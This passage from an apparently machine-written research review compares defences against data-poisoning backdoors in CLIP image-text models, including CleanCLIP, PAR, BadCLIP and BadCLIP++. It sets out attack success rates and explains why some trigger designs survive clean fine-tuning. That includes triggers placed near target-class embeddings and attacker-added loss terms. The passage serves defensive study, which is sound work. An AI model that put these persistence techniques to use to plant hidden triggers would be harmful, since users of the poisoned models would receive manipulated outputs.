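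From these results, Bansal and colleagues concluded that backdoors triggered by visible patches are harder to remove than those triggered by patterns that cover the whole image. Later experiments with CleanCLIP don't support this as a general rule, since Blended was at least as persistent as the BadNet patch in three other studies.

Clean data from elsewhere also worked, at a higher cost. They tried 100,000 pairs from COCO, whose captions people wrote for research, and from SBU Captions, a collection of photos with captions from the web:

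| Trigger | ASR after COCO | ASR after SBU |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 0% | 19.74% |
| WaNet | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 5.96% | 0.04% |

Clean accuracy fell from an average of 18.88% to about 15.1% after fine-tuning on either COCO or SBU. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these data differ too much from CC3M. But they also raised the learning rate to 0.0005, 50 times the rate they used with CC3M pairs and as high as the peak rate in pretraining. That could easily explain the loss of accuracy, and perhaps some of the backdoor removal. COCO removed Blended but left much of BadNet, while SBU did the reverse. This difference may be partly chance, because each combination of dataset and attack was run only once.

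The number of poisoned pairs had a modest effect on how often the trigger worked after fine-tuning. With a weight of 8 on the self-supervised term, the BadNet trigger still worked on 2.38% of images in the model with 75 poisoned pairs, 3.66% with 300, and 7.7% with 1,500. All three backdoors had worked on at least 95% of images before fine-tuning, so models with similar initial success rates can differ somewhat in how firmly they have learned the trigger.

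CleanCLIP removed less of the backdoor from models pretrained on smaller datasets. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in each dataset, the BadNet trigger still succeeded 24.66% of the time after fine-tuning for a model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million. The real effect of dataset size is probably smaller, because these runs may not all have used the same weight for the self-supervised term. The paper gives the weight as 1 for all of them, but elsewhere it reports 7.7% for 3 million pairs with a weight of 8, and 10.46% with a weight of 1. Raising the weight to 8 also cut the result for 500,000 pairs from 24.66% to 14%. At equal weights, the trigger succeeded about twice as often in the model trained on 500,000 pairs as in the one trained on 3 million, rather than three times as often.

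### Models poisoned by fine-tuning

These models all had a zero-shot accuracy of only about 19%, so Bansal and colleagues also repaired OpenAI's CLIP model, which they had poisoned in a short fine-tuning run. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs and a learning rate of 0.000001 reduced the BadNet trigger's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. They reported no run with the CLIP loss alone, so it isn't clear how much the self-supervised term contributed.

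Later studies did include that comparison, and the plain loss removed far more than it had in 2023. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, ran it as a baseline for their own defence, as did *CleanerCLIP*, while Liang and colleagues used it to test their new attack. All three studies poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with 1,500 examples among 500,000 pairs. The table gives success before and after fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone, and the number of points of clean accuracy lost:

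| Study | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 99.94% → 99.8% | 99.45% → 99.0% | 99.17% → 98.0% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | 97.00% → 64.52% | 99.62% → 57.85% | 98.37% → 32.45% | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| *CleanerCLIP* | 91.28% → 62.14% | 68.7% → 40.45% | 91.83% → 0.57% | 4.3 to 6.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | 96.51% → 43.52% | 97.61% → 19.72% | 86% → 48.5% | 0.2 to 1.4 |

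A higher learning rate during cleaning can't explain why the later studies removed more. Two of them used a lower rate than Bansal and colleagues:

| | Bansal and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | *CleanerCLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before poisoning | Untrained | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Passes over the poisoned data | 64 | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate for poisoning | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
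| Clean pairs from CC3M | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cleaning steps | 15,600 | 15,600 | 78,000 |
| Learning rate for cleaning | 0.00001 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000045 |

The models differed much more in how they learned the backdoor. AdamW moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so the number of steps times the learning rate crudely limits how far a run can move a weight. For the model that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, this limit was about 4,800 times higher in pretraining than in the cleaning run. In *CleanerCLIP* it was about 18 times higher in the cleaning run than in the poisoning run, and for Liang and colleagues the two limits were similar. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because a long pretraining run does much more than plant a backdoor. Still, it isn't surprising that a short cleaning run could undo much of a light poisoning run and almost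 none of a heavy one.

The clean data also differed more from what the later models had been trained on. OpenAI hadn't trained CLIP on CC3M in particular, and fine-tuning on it changed the model noticeably. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an unpoisoned copy the same way, its accuracy fell from 59.69% to 55.38%. The four points that their poisoned models lost are therefore due to the fine-tuning itself. In the 2023 experiment, fine-tuning with the plain loss lowered accuracy by less than a point and removed almost none of the backdoor.

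The amount of cleaning doesn't fully explain how much of a backdoor survives. *CleanerCLIP* used five times as many steps as Liang and colleagues, at the same learning rate, yet in both studies BadNet kept about two thirds of its original success rate and Blended just under three fifths. The results for WaNet differed much more, with a success rate after fine-tuning of 0.57% in *CleanerCLIP* and 32.45% in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The gap was even wider for SIG, a trigger made of faint sinusoidal stripes across the image. Plain fine-tuning cut its success rate from 80.08% to 7.71% in *CleanerCLIP*, but only from 89.48% to 80.38% in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Neither paper explains these differences, so a single result for WaNet or SIG should carry little weight.

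Kong and colleagues fine-tuned on a different kind of clean data, 16 photos from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CLIP loss needs captions, which they presumably made from the class names. Their model lost little accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning changed it, because they also measured accuracy on ImageNet, and training on ImageNet photos may have made up for forgetting elsewhere.

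Their run is also close to an experiment that the work on supervised fine-tuning lacks. They trained a poisoned model on clean, labelled photos of the test classes and still used the text encoder to choose the class afterwards. The BadNet trigger still worked on 43.52% of images. This suggests that clean ImageNet photos don't reliably remove a backdoor from the encoder, although the run used only 16,000 photos, less than a third as many as Bansal and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning.

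### CleanCLIP across studies

The results for CleanCLIP agree better than those for the plain loss. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, add a fifth set of figures. They poisoned OpenAI's model with 2,000 examples among 400,000 pairs, at a learning rate ten times higher than in the other fine-tuning studies, and cleaned it with 250,000 pairs. After CleanCLIP, the attack success rates were:

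| Study | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | 17.13% | 18.43% | 14.24% | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| *CleanerCLIP* | 1.88% | 13.29% | 0.53% | 6.7 to 6.8 |
| Singh and colleagues | 14.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | 19.4% | 8.11% | 26.47% | 0.4 to 1.3 |

For BadNet, the self-supervised term lowered the attack success rate in every study that also tested the plain loss. Liang and colleagues measured 17.13% with the term and 64.52% without it, using the same data, steps and learning rate. Accuracy was less than half a point lower with the term. In *CleanerCLIP*, the term made no difference to WaNet's success rate, which plain fine-tuning had already reduced to 0.57%.

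CleanCLIP usually weakens BadNet and Blended backdoors rather than removing them, typically leaving attack success rates of 10% to 20%. An attacker who can submit the same picture several times with the patch in different places might need only a few attempts to succeed.

### The loss or the size of the update?

Supervised fine-tuning brought the BadNet trigger to 0% in the same CC3M model on which the plain CLIP loss achieved almost nothing. It would be easy to conclude that labels remove backdoors and captions don't, but the two runs also had different learning rates:

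| Fine-tuning by Bansal and colleagues | Steps | Learning rate | Steps × learning rate | BadNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 50,000 photos | 7,800 | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Supervised, 5,000 photos | 780 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0% |
| CLIP loss, 100,000 pairs | 15,600 | 0.00001 | 0.16 | 99.8% |
| CleanCLIP, 100,000 pairs | 15,600 | 0.00001 | 0.16 | 10.46% |

The main supervised run took half as many steps as the contrastive runs, but each step could be ten times larger. The total distance the weights moved can't be the full explanation, since the supervised run on 5,000 photos had a lower limit on that distance than the plain contrastive run and still ended at 0%. Large steps may do damage that many small ones don't, and a new classifier starts from random weights, which sends strong gradients back into the encoder. The new classifier may also have hidden part of the backdoor. Running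 the plain CLIP loss at a learning rate of 0.0001 would help separate these explanations, but Bansal and colleagues don't report such a run.

The comparison between the plain loss and CleanCLIP is much cleaner because only the loss changed, so the drop from 99.8% to 10.46% must come from the self-supervised term.

Singh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different trigger. They replaced the noise in the BadNet patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide. The new patch worked on 99.8% of images before cleaning, and they ran CleanCLIP with several settings:

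| Passes | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps × learning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 512 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 256 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 256 | 0.00003 | 0.15 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 256 | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

Larger updates removed more of the backdoor but also lowered the model's accuracy more. Accuracy was 57.6% before cleaning, and it fell by nearly eight points when the trigger's success rate was reduced to 16.8%. The last two rows have almost the same accuracy but quite different success rates, which fits the idea that a few large steps remove more of the backdoor than many smaller ones.

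They then raised the weight of the self-supervised term to as high as 1,000, and the attack success rate stayed roughly constant. They concluded that CleanCLIP cleans a model by moving its parameters away from their poisoned values, and that the additional loss contributes nothing.

That conclusion holds for the striped patch but not for the noise patch, where the self-supervised term made a large difference in four studies at equal or similar settings. A test by Singh and colleagues also points to a more limited conclusion. They used a trigger that lays faint stripes over the whole image, and added stripes to the alterations that CleanCLIP applies to its image copies. After cleaning, the trigger still worked on 61.8% of images with the standard alterations, but on only 0.1% when stripes were added, and accuracy was no lower. Adding stripes helped only a little against a trigger made of overlaid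 text, whose success rate fell from 42.4% to 34.6%.

The self-supervised term therefore seems to remove a backdoor when the alterations resemble the trigger. This fits the simplified encoder, in which training changes the trigger detector only if an altered image activates it. Singh and colleagues argue similarly and suggest that CleanCLIP handles noise triggers well because its alterations include random noise. This part of the explanation is less certain, because AutoAugment as published doesn't add noise, though some of its operations can make an image grainy. When the alterations don't resemble the trigger, a defender has to rely on larger updates and accept the loss of accuracy.

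### The backdoor below first place

An attack success rate counts only the images for which the target comes first. *CleanerCLIP* also reports how often "banana" is among the model's top ten classes, which would happen for about 1% of images if the ranking were random. After repair with CleanCLIP, the results were:

| Trigger | "Banana" in first place | "Banana" in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1.88% | 17.11% |
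| Blended | 13.29% | 47.97% |
| WaNet | 0.53% | 4.58% |

The BadNet backdoor looks almost gone by the usual measure, but the trigger still shifts many images towards the target class. A task with only 50 classes, including "banana", lacks most of the classes that outrank "banana" on ImageNet, so the trigger may succeed more often there than the ImageNet figure suggests.

A backdoor can also succeed more often in retrieval, where the model searches for captions that match an image, than in classification. Singh and colleagues added triggers to COCO photos and counted how often a caption about the target appeared among the top five results. After CleanCLIP, this happened for 44.3% of images with the Blended trigger, compared with a 19.5% success rate in zero-shot classification. For BadNet, the rates were 19.4% in retrieval and 14.5% in classification.

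Liang and colleagues found that much less of the backdoor remained in a similar test. After they applied CleanCLIP with COCO's own training captions, the target appeared in the top ten results for only 0.42% of queries with the Blended trigger and 1.56% with BadNet. Clean data that closely match the user's task may be more effective, but the two studies also differed in how they poisoned and fine-tuned their models.

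## Which backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, and why?

CleanCLIP often fails on models whose pretraining already included a self-supervised term. One such model had to lose 45% of its accuracy before the BadNet trigger's success rate fell to 5%. CleanCLIP also fails on backdoors whose trigger already makes an image resemble the target class. BadCLIP, an attack designed around this resemblance, still worked on 89.60% of images after CleanCLIP, and its successor BadCLIP++ worked on 99.98%. In the same experiments, BadNet's success rate dropped to about 17%.

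The evidence that these backdoors survive is better than the explanations of why they do.

### Models pretrained with a self-supervised term

Several successors to CLIP add a self-supervised term to the pretraining loss because it tends to make the model more accurate. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested how this term affects later attempts to remove a backdoor. They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on CC3M and on 6 million pairs from CC12M, with the BadNet patch on 0.05% of the images. For each dataset, they trained one model with the CLIP loss alone and one with the self-supervised term added. The trigger worked on more than 99% of images in all four models.

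They then ran CleanCLIP on each model for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. They tried between 12 and 23 learning rates per model and measured accuracy and attack success after every pass. A model counted as clean if the trigger worked on at most 5% of images. They repeated the comparison with the label-consistent attack, with a vision transformer, and with OpenAI's CLIP poisoned by fine-tuning. For OpenAI's CLIP, they tried up to 85 learning rates.

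The table compares the accuracy of the best clean version with the accuracy before cleaning. The changes are relative, so a fall from 23.86% to 13.05% is a loss of 45%.

| Poisoned model | CLIP loss only | With self-supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs, label-consistent attack | +10% | −16% |
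| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |

In every row, cleaning reduced accuracy more when the model had been trained with the extra term, though the size of the difference varied widely. Cleaning also reduced the accuracy of some models trained with the CLIP loss alone. The vision transformer lost 30% of its accuracy, and OpenAI's CLIP fell from 60.30% to about 50%. Only the ResNet-50 models trained from scratch lost no accuracy.

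Bansal and colleagues had left the BadNet trigger working on 10.46% of images in a similar CC3M model. Verma and colleagues got that figure below 5% with twice as many passes and a search over learning rates. They also chose the best version by its attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger.

A backdoor's success rate before cleaning was a poor predictor of how hard it was to remove. In OpenAI's CLIP, the trigger worked on 90.24% of images after poisoning with the extra term and on 99.20% without it. Yet removing the backdoor trained with the extra term lowered accuracy about twice as much.

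### Is the extra term really the cause?

The two kinds of model also differed in batch size, which was 256 for the CLIP loss alone and 128 with the extra term. The models with the extra term therefore updated their weights twice as often in each pass over the poisoned data. More training on poisoned data can make a backdoor harder to remove, so this might explain part of the difference.

Small batches probably don't fully explain why some backdoors resist cleaning, since they don't make a model resistant by themselves. Bansal and colleagues trained their CC3M model with the CLIP loss alone and batches of 128, and CleanCLIP removed most of its backdoor while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

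The simplified encoder used above to explain CleanCLIP suggests how the extra term could do so. In that encoder, the self-supervised term weakens a backdoor only if altered photos happen to activate the trigger detector. If pretraining already included the term, the remaining detector is probably one that altered photos rarely activate, so using the same term during cleaning would have little effect on it. Pretraining with the term also teaches the encoder to give a triggered image and its altered copy similar embeddings, which should make the detector work despite changes in colour, contrast and angle.

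Verma and colleagues also considered whether cleaning fails because it uses the same loss as pretraining. To test this, they added a third term to the cleaning loss, which trained the image encoder to sort images into 1,000 groups. In one version, the groups came from a much stronger model that classifies 83% of ImageNet photos correctly. Cleaning still failed, and they concluded that the extra pretraining term implants the backdoor more strongly. But the test doesn't rule out the explanation above, because the third term also used only clean images. If ordinary photos no longer activate the trigger detector, a new loss on them won't necessarily affect it.

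Penalising large weights didn't help remove the backdoor from the model trained on 6 million pairs, nor did shrinking the weights and adding noise to them before cleaning. Giving the self-supervised term up to eight times its usual weight made no consistent difference.

With up to 100 cleaning passes instead of 20, the model lost 24% of its accuracy rather than 45%, which is still a large loss. When the clean data was doubled to 200,000 pairs, the model lost about 90%, probably because that search included no learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. The original search had tried four in that range.

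### Does the term raise or lower accuracy?

Verma and colleagues advise people who train on web data to use the CLIP loss alone, accepting slightly lower accuracy in return for a model that is easier to clean. Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite effect on accuracy. These are the zero-shot accuracies of the CC3M models with the BadNet backdoor:

| Study | CLIP loss only | With self-supervised term |
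|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 19.06% | 16.62% |
| Verma and colleagues | 16.00% | 17.04% |

The models with the extra term are almost equally accurate in the two studies. The disagreement comes mainly from the models trained with the CLIP loss alone, which are three points less accurate in the later study.

The comparison model's training settings are a plausible reason. Verma and colleagues trained it with twice the batch size that Bansal and colleagues used, and so with about half as many weight updates, and they set the peak learning rate to 0.001 instead of 0.0005. Their model with the extra loss term used the same batch size as Bansal and colleagues. Their two models therefore differ in batch size as well as loss, and the apparent gain from the extra term may come partly from the comparison model's training settings.

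They chose the most accurate version of the model trained with the CLIP loss, then chose the version of the other model that came closest to that accuracy, so that both would start cleaning from a similar level. The 17.04% may therefore understate what the extra term can achieve. They don't discuss the earlier result, and neither study varies the batch size and learning rate separately, so the reason remains uncertain. If Bansal and colleagues are right about models of this size, following the advice would not reduce accuracy.

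### Poison left in the cleaning data

CleanCLIP assumes the defender has data with no poison in it. If 0.05% of a web dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 pairs will contain about 50 poisoned ones. Verma and colleagues tested what happens if a defender finds all but five of these.

When the cleaning data contained five poisoned pairs, the models trained with the CLIP loss alone could keep their accuracy, but the trigger still worked on 30% to 50% of images. The model trained on 6 million pairs with the extra term had to lose about 80% of its accuracy to bring the trigger's success rate down to 5%. For the CC3M model trained with the extra term, no setting brought the success rate below 90%.

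Although there are only five pairs, the model trains on each one 20 times, so they reinforce the backdoor 100 times over about 15,600 steps. The model gets hardly any other training signal about images with the patch.

The CC3M result is less certain than it looks because the learning-rate search for this model went up to 0.004 with fully clean data, but only to 0.00003 with the five poisoned pairs. The lower learning rates could explain some of the failure to remove the backdoor, and a run on fully clean data at those rates would have shown how much.

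### When to stop cleaning

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure the model's accuracy during cleaning but not the attack success rate. This hardly matters for the model trained on 6 million pairs with the CLIP loss alone. Verma and colleagues plotted both measures during cleaning at several learning rates and found that the model moved smoothly towards high accuracy and low attack success, then stayed there. The defender can therefore run the cleaning for as long as their compute allows and keep the final model.

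With the extra term, the best version of the model usually appeared partway through the run. Further cleaning could lower accuracy and make the trigger work more often again, even though the data contained no poison. A defender would have no obvious way to tell when to stop. The losses in the table above are therefore best cases, because the researchers used the trigger to pick those versions.

### Triggers that already resemble the target

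Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP (2023) to survive fine-tuning. They reason that clean data remove a backdoor by contradicting what the model learned from the poisoned data. A defender who wants to preserve accuracy will choose clean data similar to the original training data. The attacker can therefore avoid the contradiction by making triggered images resemble real photos of the target in the encoder's embedding space and pairing them with natural captions about the target.

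A backdoor's survival is better explained by which features it uses, since clean pairs don't contradict an ordinary backdoor either. A random noise patch needs its own detector, which training can damage without losing anything useful to the model. A trigger that resembles a banana to the encoder can rely on the features that recognise real bananas. Training can't easily remove those features, because the loss on clean pictures of bananas would rise.

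The results fit this idea. The figures for BadCLIP++ come from the 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues, and the others come from the 2023 paper. In both, the researchers poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning and then cleaned it with 100,000 pairs from CC3M. SIG is the trigger made of faint stripes, and TrojVQA is a patch attack designed for models that answer questions about images.

| Attack | ASR before cleaning | After the CLIP loss alone | After CleanCLIP |
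|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

You can't tell from a cleaned model's accuracy that it still has a backdoor. After cleaning, accuracy was 53.98% for BadCLIP and 54.45% for BadCLIP++, compared with 55.44% for an unpoisoned model given the same treatment.

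For SIG, the 2026 paper reports a success rate of 80.38% after fine-tuning with the CLIP loss and 30.89% after CleanCLIP. The 2023 paper reports the same two numbers, but as the rates before any cleaning and after fine-tuning with the CLIP loss. The numbers are probably off by one column in the later table. If so, plain fine-tuning weakens SIG about as much as it weakens WaNet, and the large gap between these experiments and *CleanerCLIP* mostly disappears.

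Cleaning with different data didn't help against BadCLIP. With 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions, accuracy fell to 49.52%, but the trigger still worked on 87.21% of images. BadNet's success rate fell to 10.51% in the same test. BadCLIP also partly survived a change of classifier. After CleanCLIP, a linear probe on the encoder still assigned 66.40% of triggered images to the target class.

The contrast is even larger in retrieval. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models with CleanCLIP, using COCO's training captions, and then tested them with triggered queries. The target was the first result for 58.90% of queries with BadCLIP and 0.40% with BadNet. With BadCLIP, it was in the top ten for 95.94%. With BadCLIP++, it was the first result for 96.62%.

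### Is it the position near real photos?

BadCLIP's design pulls triggered images towards captions about bananas as well as towards photos of them. Liang and colleagues tested these two parts separately:

| Version of the trigger | ASR before cleaning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Close to banana captions only | 98.52% | 74.47% |
| Close to banana photos only | 97.17% | 65.24% |
| Close to both | 98.62% | 87.56% |
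| Both, with selected images for poisoning | 98.81% | 89.60% |

All four versions do far better than BadNet's 17.13%, but closeness to the captions contributes at least as much as closeness to the photos. This somewhat weakens the explanation based on real photos of the target. A broader explanation may be that a backdoor lasts if the encoder needs to change very little to learn it.

In the extreme case, the trigger would work without any poisoning. As with TransTroj, some of BadCLIP's success after cleaning might therefore come from the trigger pattern itself rather than the weights. The poisoned weights must still contribute, because the attack worked more often as the number of poisoned pairs rose, up to 1,500. The paper doesn't report how well the trigger works on a model that was never poisoned but had the same fine-tuning.

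### BadCLIP++ and control over training

BadCLIP++ uses the same idea with a different trigger and poisoned captions that keep most of their original wording. The full attack also adds terms to the training loss. One ties triggered images more closely to their captions, and another penalises changes to weights that matter for ordinary images. This requires control over training, so the full attack is open to someone who publishes a poisoned model but not to someone who only plants image-caption pairs on the web.

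Liang and colleagues report how much each kind of attacker achieves:

| Attack | ASR before cleaning | After the CLIP loss alone | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
| BadCLIP++ with the caption term | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP++ with both terms | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

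The 99.98% figure therefore applies only when the attacker trains the model. With poisoned data alone, BadCLIP++ persists slightly less well than the original BadCLIP with its more conspicuous captions. When both attacks use mixed captions, BadCLIP++ persists much better.

Two of these results are odd. With only the caption term added, CleanCLIP left more of the backdoor than the plain CLIP loss did, although it usually removes more. The full results also list the same accuracy after CleanCLIP, 54.39%, for three different versions of the attack, which may be a copying error. The overall pattern is probably right, but small differences between the versions mean little.

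### The mathematical argument for persistence

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof, for a single training step on clean data, that clean fine-tuning need not weaken the backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is the CLIP loss on triggered images paired with captions about the target. It is low when the model has learned those pairs well. Let $g_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradient of this loss and $g_{\text{ft}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. With step size $\eta$, the clean step changes the weights by $-\eta g_{\text{ft}}$.

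To a first approximation, this changes the backdoor loss by the inner product of $g_{\text{bd}}$ with the change in the weights, or $-\eta\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle$. The loss surface is curved, so the approximation has an error. If the curvature along the step is at most $\kappa$, the error can add at most $\tfrac12\kappa$ times the squared length of the step. Together these give

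$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac12\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, so the clean step tends to lower the backdoor loss too. The second term is positive but shrinks faster as the step gets smaller. The backdoor loss can't rise if the right-hand side is zero or less. Dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives the largest safe step size:

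$$\eta\le\frac{2\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle}{\kappa\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}=\frac{2\cos\theta}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Better alignment and a flatter loss surface both allow larger steps. If the gradients are at right angles or point in opposing directions, no positive step size is guaranteed to be safe.

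The argument therefore needs a reason for the gradients to align, and this is where the position of triggered images comes in. Let $u$ be the difference between the average embedding of real banana photos and that of other photos, with length $m$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average triggered image and the average banana photo, with length at most $\varepsilon$. The proof represents the clean gradient, at the level of embeddings, by $u$ and the backdoor gradient by $u+\Delta$. Then

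$$\langle u,u+\Delta\rangle=m^2+\langle u,\Delta\rangle\ge m^2-m\varepsilon=m(m-\varepsilon)$$

This is positive if triggered images are closer to the banana photos than the banana photos are to everything else. The condition for weights is stricter, $m>K\varepsilon$, because some weight changes affect embeddings much more than others. $K$ is the ratio of the largest of these effects to the smallest. It could be enormous in a large network, and the paper doesn't report it.

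Using $u$ to represent the clean gradient is also a strong simplification. It assumes that clean training mainly separates bananas from other things, but most batches of 64 web images contain no banana.

### How well the measurements fit

Liang and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients, using only models in which triggered images were already close to the banana photos. For BadCLIP++, the cosine averaged 0.035 (an angle of 88 degrees) and was positive in 75% of batches. After fine-tuning on clean data, it averaged 0.045 and was positive in 92% of batches.

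The gradients seem to be weakly aligned, but a quarter of the batches went against the prediction. Aligned gradients aren't necessary for a backdoor to survive, since BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP even though its cosines average close to zero and only 42% are positive.

The curvature measurements fit the argument better. The largest curvature of the backdoor loss was 160,000 for BadCLIP++, 327,000 for BadCLIP, and 423,000 for BadCLIP with mixed captions. Ranking the three by success rate after CleanCLIP gives the same order. This is suggestive at most, because there are only three models and they differ in other ways.

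These numbers also give a rough estimate of the largest safe step size. If the two gradients have the same length, the limit is 2 × 0.035 / 160,000, or about 0.0000004. The learning rate during cleaning was 0.0000045, about ten times higher. The comparison is imprecise because the formula describes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. The largest curvature is also a worst case, and the curvature along a typical step may be much lower. Above the limit, the proof no longer rules out a rise in the backdoor loss, but the loss may not rise.

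The assumption of equal gradients probably favours the argument. Once a model has learned the backdoor well, the backdoor loss is near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero. The safe step size then shrinks towards zero too, because almost any movement away from a minimum raises the loss. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most thoroughly learned backdoors.

The alignment result is also local, so its conditions would have to hold again at each of the roughly 15,600 cleaning steps. The proof assumes that the weights stay in a region where triggered images match their captions closely, and the paper attributes this to the terms that the attacker added to the loss. Those terms affect the weights that cleaning starts from, but a defender doesn't use them, so nothing in the cleaning itself keeps the weights in that region. The result also covers only the CLIP loss, not the self-supervised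 term in CleanCLIP, so even if its assumptions hold, it doesn't explain the 99.98%.

### From a loss to a success rate

The paper describes its result as a "non-increasing upper bound" on the attack success rate. An upper bound can't show that an attack persists, because a success rate of zero would satisfy it. Showing persistence requires a lower bound. The inequality also concerns a loss, which can fall while the success rate falls too.

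Suppose a two-class classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.6 on each of two triggered images. Both attacks succeed, and the average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability, is 0.51. If training changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.4, the average loss drops to 0.46, but the success rate also drops, from 100% to 50%.

A very low loss would give a useful guarantee. Whenever the classifier prefers another class, the target's probability is at most one half, so that image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The average loss $L$ therefore limits the share of failures, and

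$$\text{ASR}\ge1-\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

An average loss of 0.05 would guarantee a success rate of at least 92% if the loss compared each image with the names of the classes. The backdoor loss in the proof instead compares triggered images with the captions in a batch of poisoned pairs. If all of those captions mention bananas, the loss mostly measures whether the model can tell one banana caption from another, which isn't necessary for the trigger to work.

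## Do newer repair methods work better, and what do they cost?

Newer repair methods usually remove more of a backdoor than CleanCLIP does, but the gain depends heavily on the trigger and the encoder. PAR and CleanerCLIP, which fine-tune both encoders, lower clean accuracy by roughly four to seven points, and BadCLIP still succeeds on 18% to 30% of images with a ResNet-50. InverTune and class-wise prompt tuning cut BadCLIP's success rate to below 1% and lost less accuracy. But InverTune depends on correctly identifying the attacker's target class, and prompt tuning leaves the backdoor in the encoder, so it works again if the user discards the prompts.

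### How PAR works

Singh and colleagues' PAR (Perturb and Recover) fine-tunes both encoders on clean image-caption pairs with the CLIP loss while pushing their embeddings away from those of the poisoned model. They designed it to repair the model without depending on strongly altered images.

Let $\phi(x_n)$ be the new embedding of the n-th image in a batch of $B$ pairs, and $\phi_P(x_n)$ its embedding in a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The average squared distance between them is

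$$S_\phi=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\lVert\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\rVert^2$$

and $S_\psi$ is the same quantity for the captions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi\le\gamma]\,S_\phi+\mathbb{1}[S_\psi\le\gamma]\,S_\psi\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The minus sign means that training increases the distances. Once a distance passes the threshold $\gamma$, its term switches off and only the CLIP loss remains. If the model drifts back towards its poisoned state, the term switches on again.

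The threshold is a squared distance of 2.15. Two embeddings at right angles have a squared distance of 2, so an image's new embedding has to be, on average, slightly more than a right angle away from its old one. The model can still do zero-shot classification because that depends only on the positions of image and text embeddings relative to each other, and both sets of embeddings can shift together.

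The reasoning behind PAR has a gap for the same reason. If training rotated all image and text embeddings together, no similarity between them would change, including the one between a triggered image and a banana caption. The distances could reach their maximum of 4 while the backdoor worked as before. The loss doesn't guarantee that the false association breaks once the model has moved far enough, though Singh and colleagues assume it does.

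Training seems to work differently in practice. In a ResNet-50 model with a text trigger, the CLIP loss rose sharply at first, then fell once the distances reached the threshold. The attack success rate dropped in both phases. PAR apparently damages the link between images and text, then rebuilds it from clean pairs, which don't contain the trigger.

### Triggers that image alterations miss

CleanCLIP's self-supervised term works best when the altered images resemble the trigger. Singh and colleagues therefore designed triggers with a regular structure that the usual alterations don't produce. Besides the striped patch, they used three patterns that cover the whole image: coloured stripes at 3% opacity, low-contrast triangles at 15%, and the word "Watermarked" in red at 50%.

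They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP with each trigger and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs from CC3M. Each cell gives the attack success rate after CleanCLIP, then after PAR. For COCO, an attack succeeds if a caption about the target is among the top five results:

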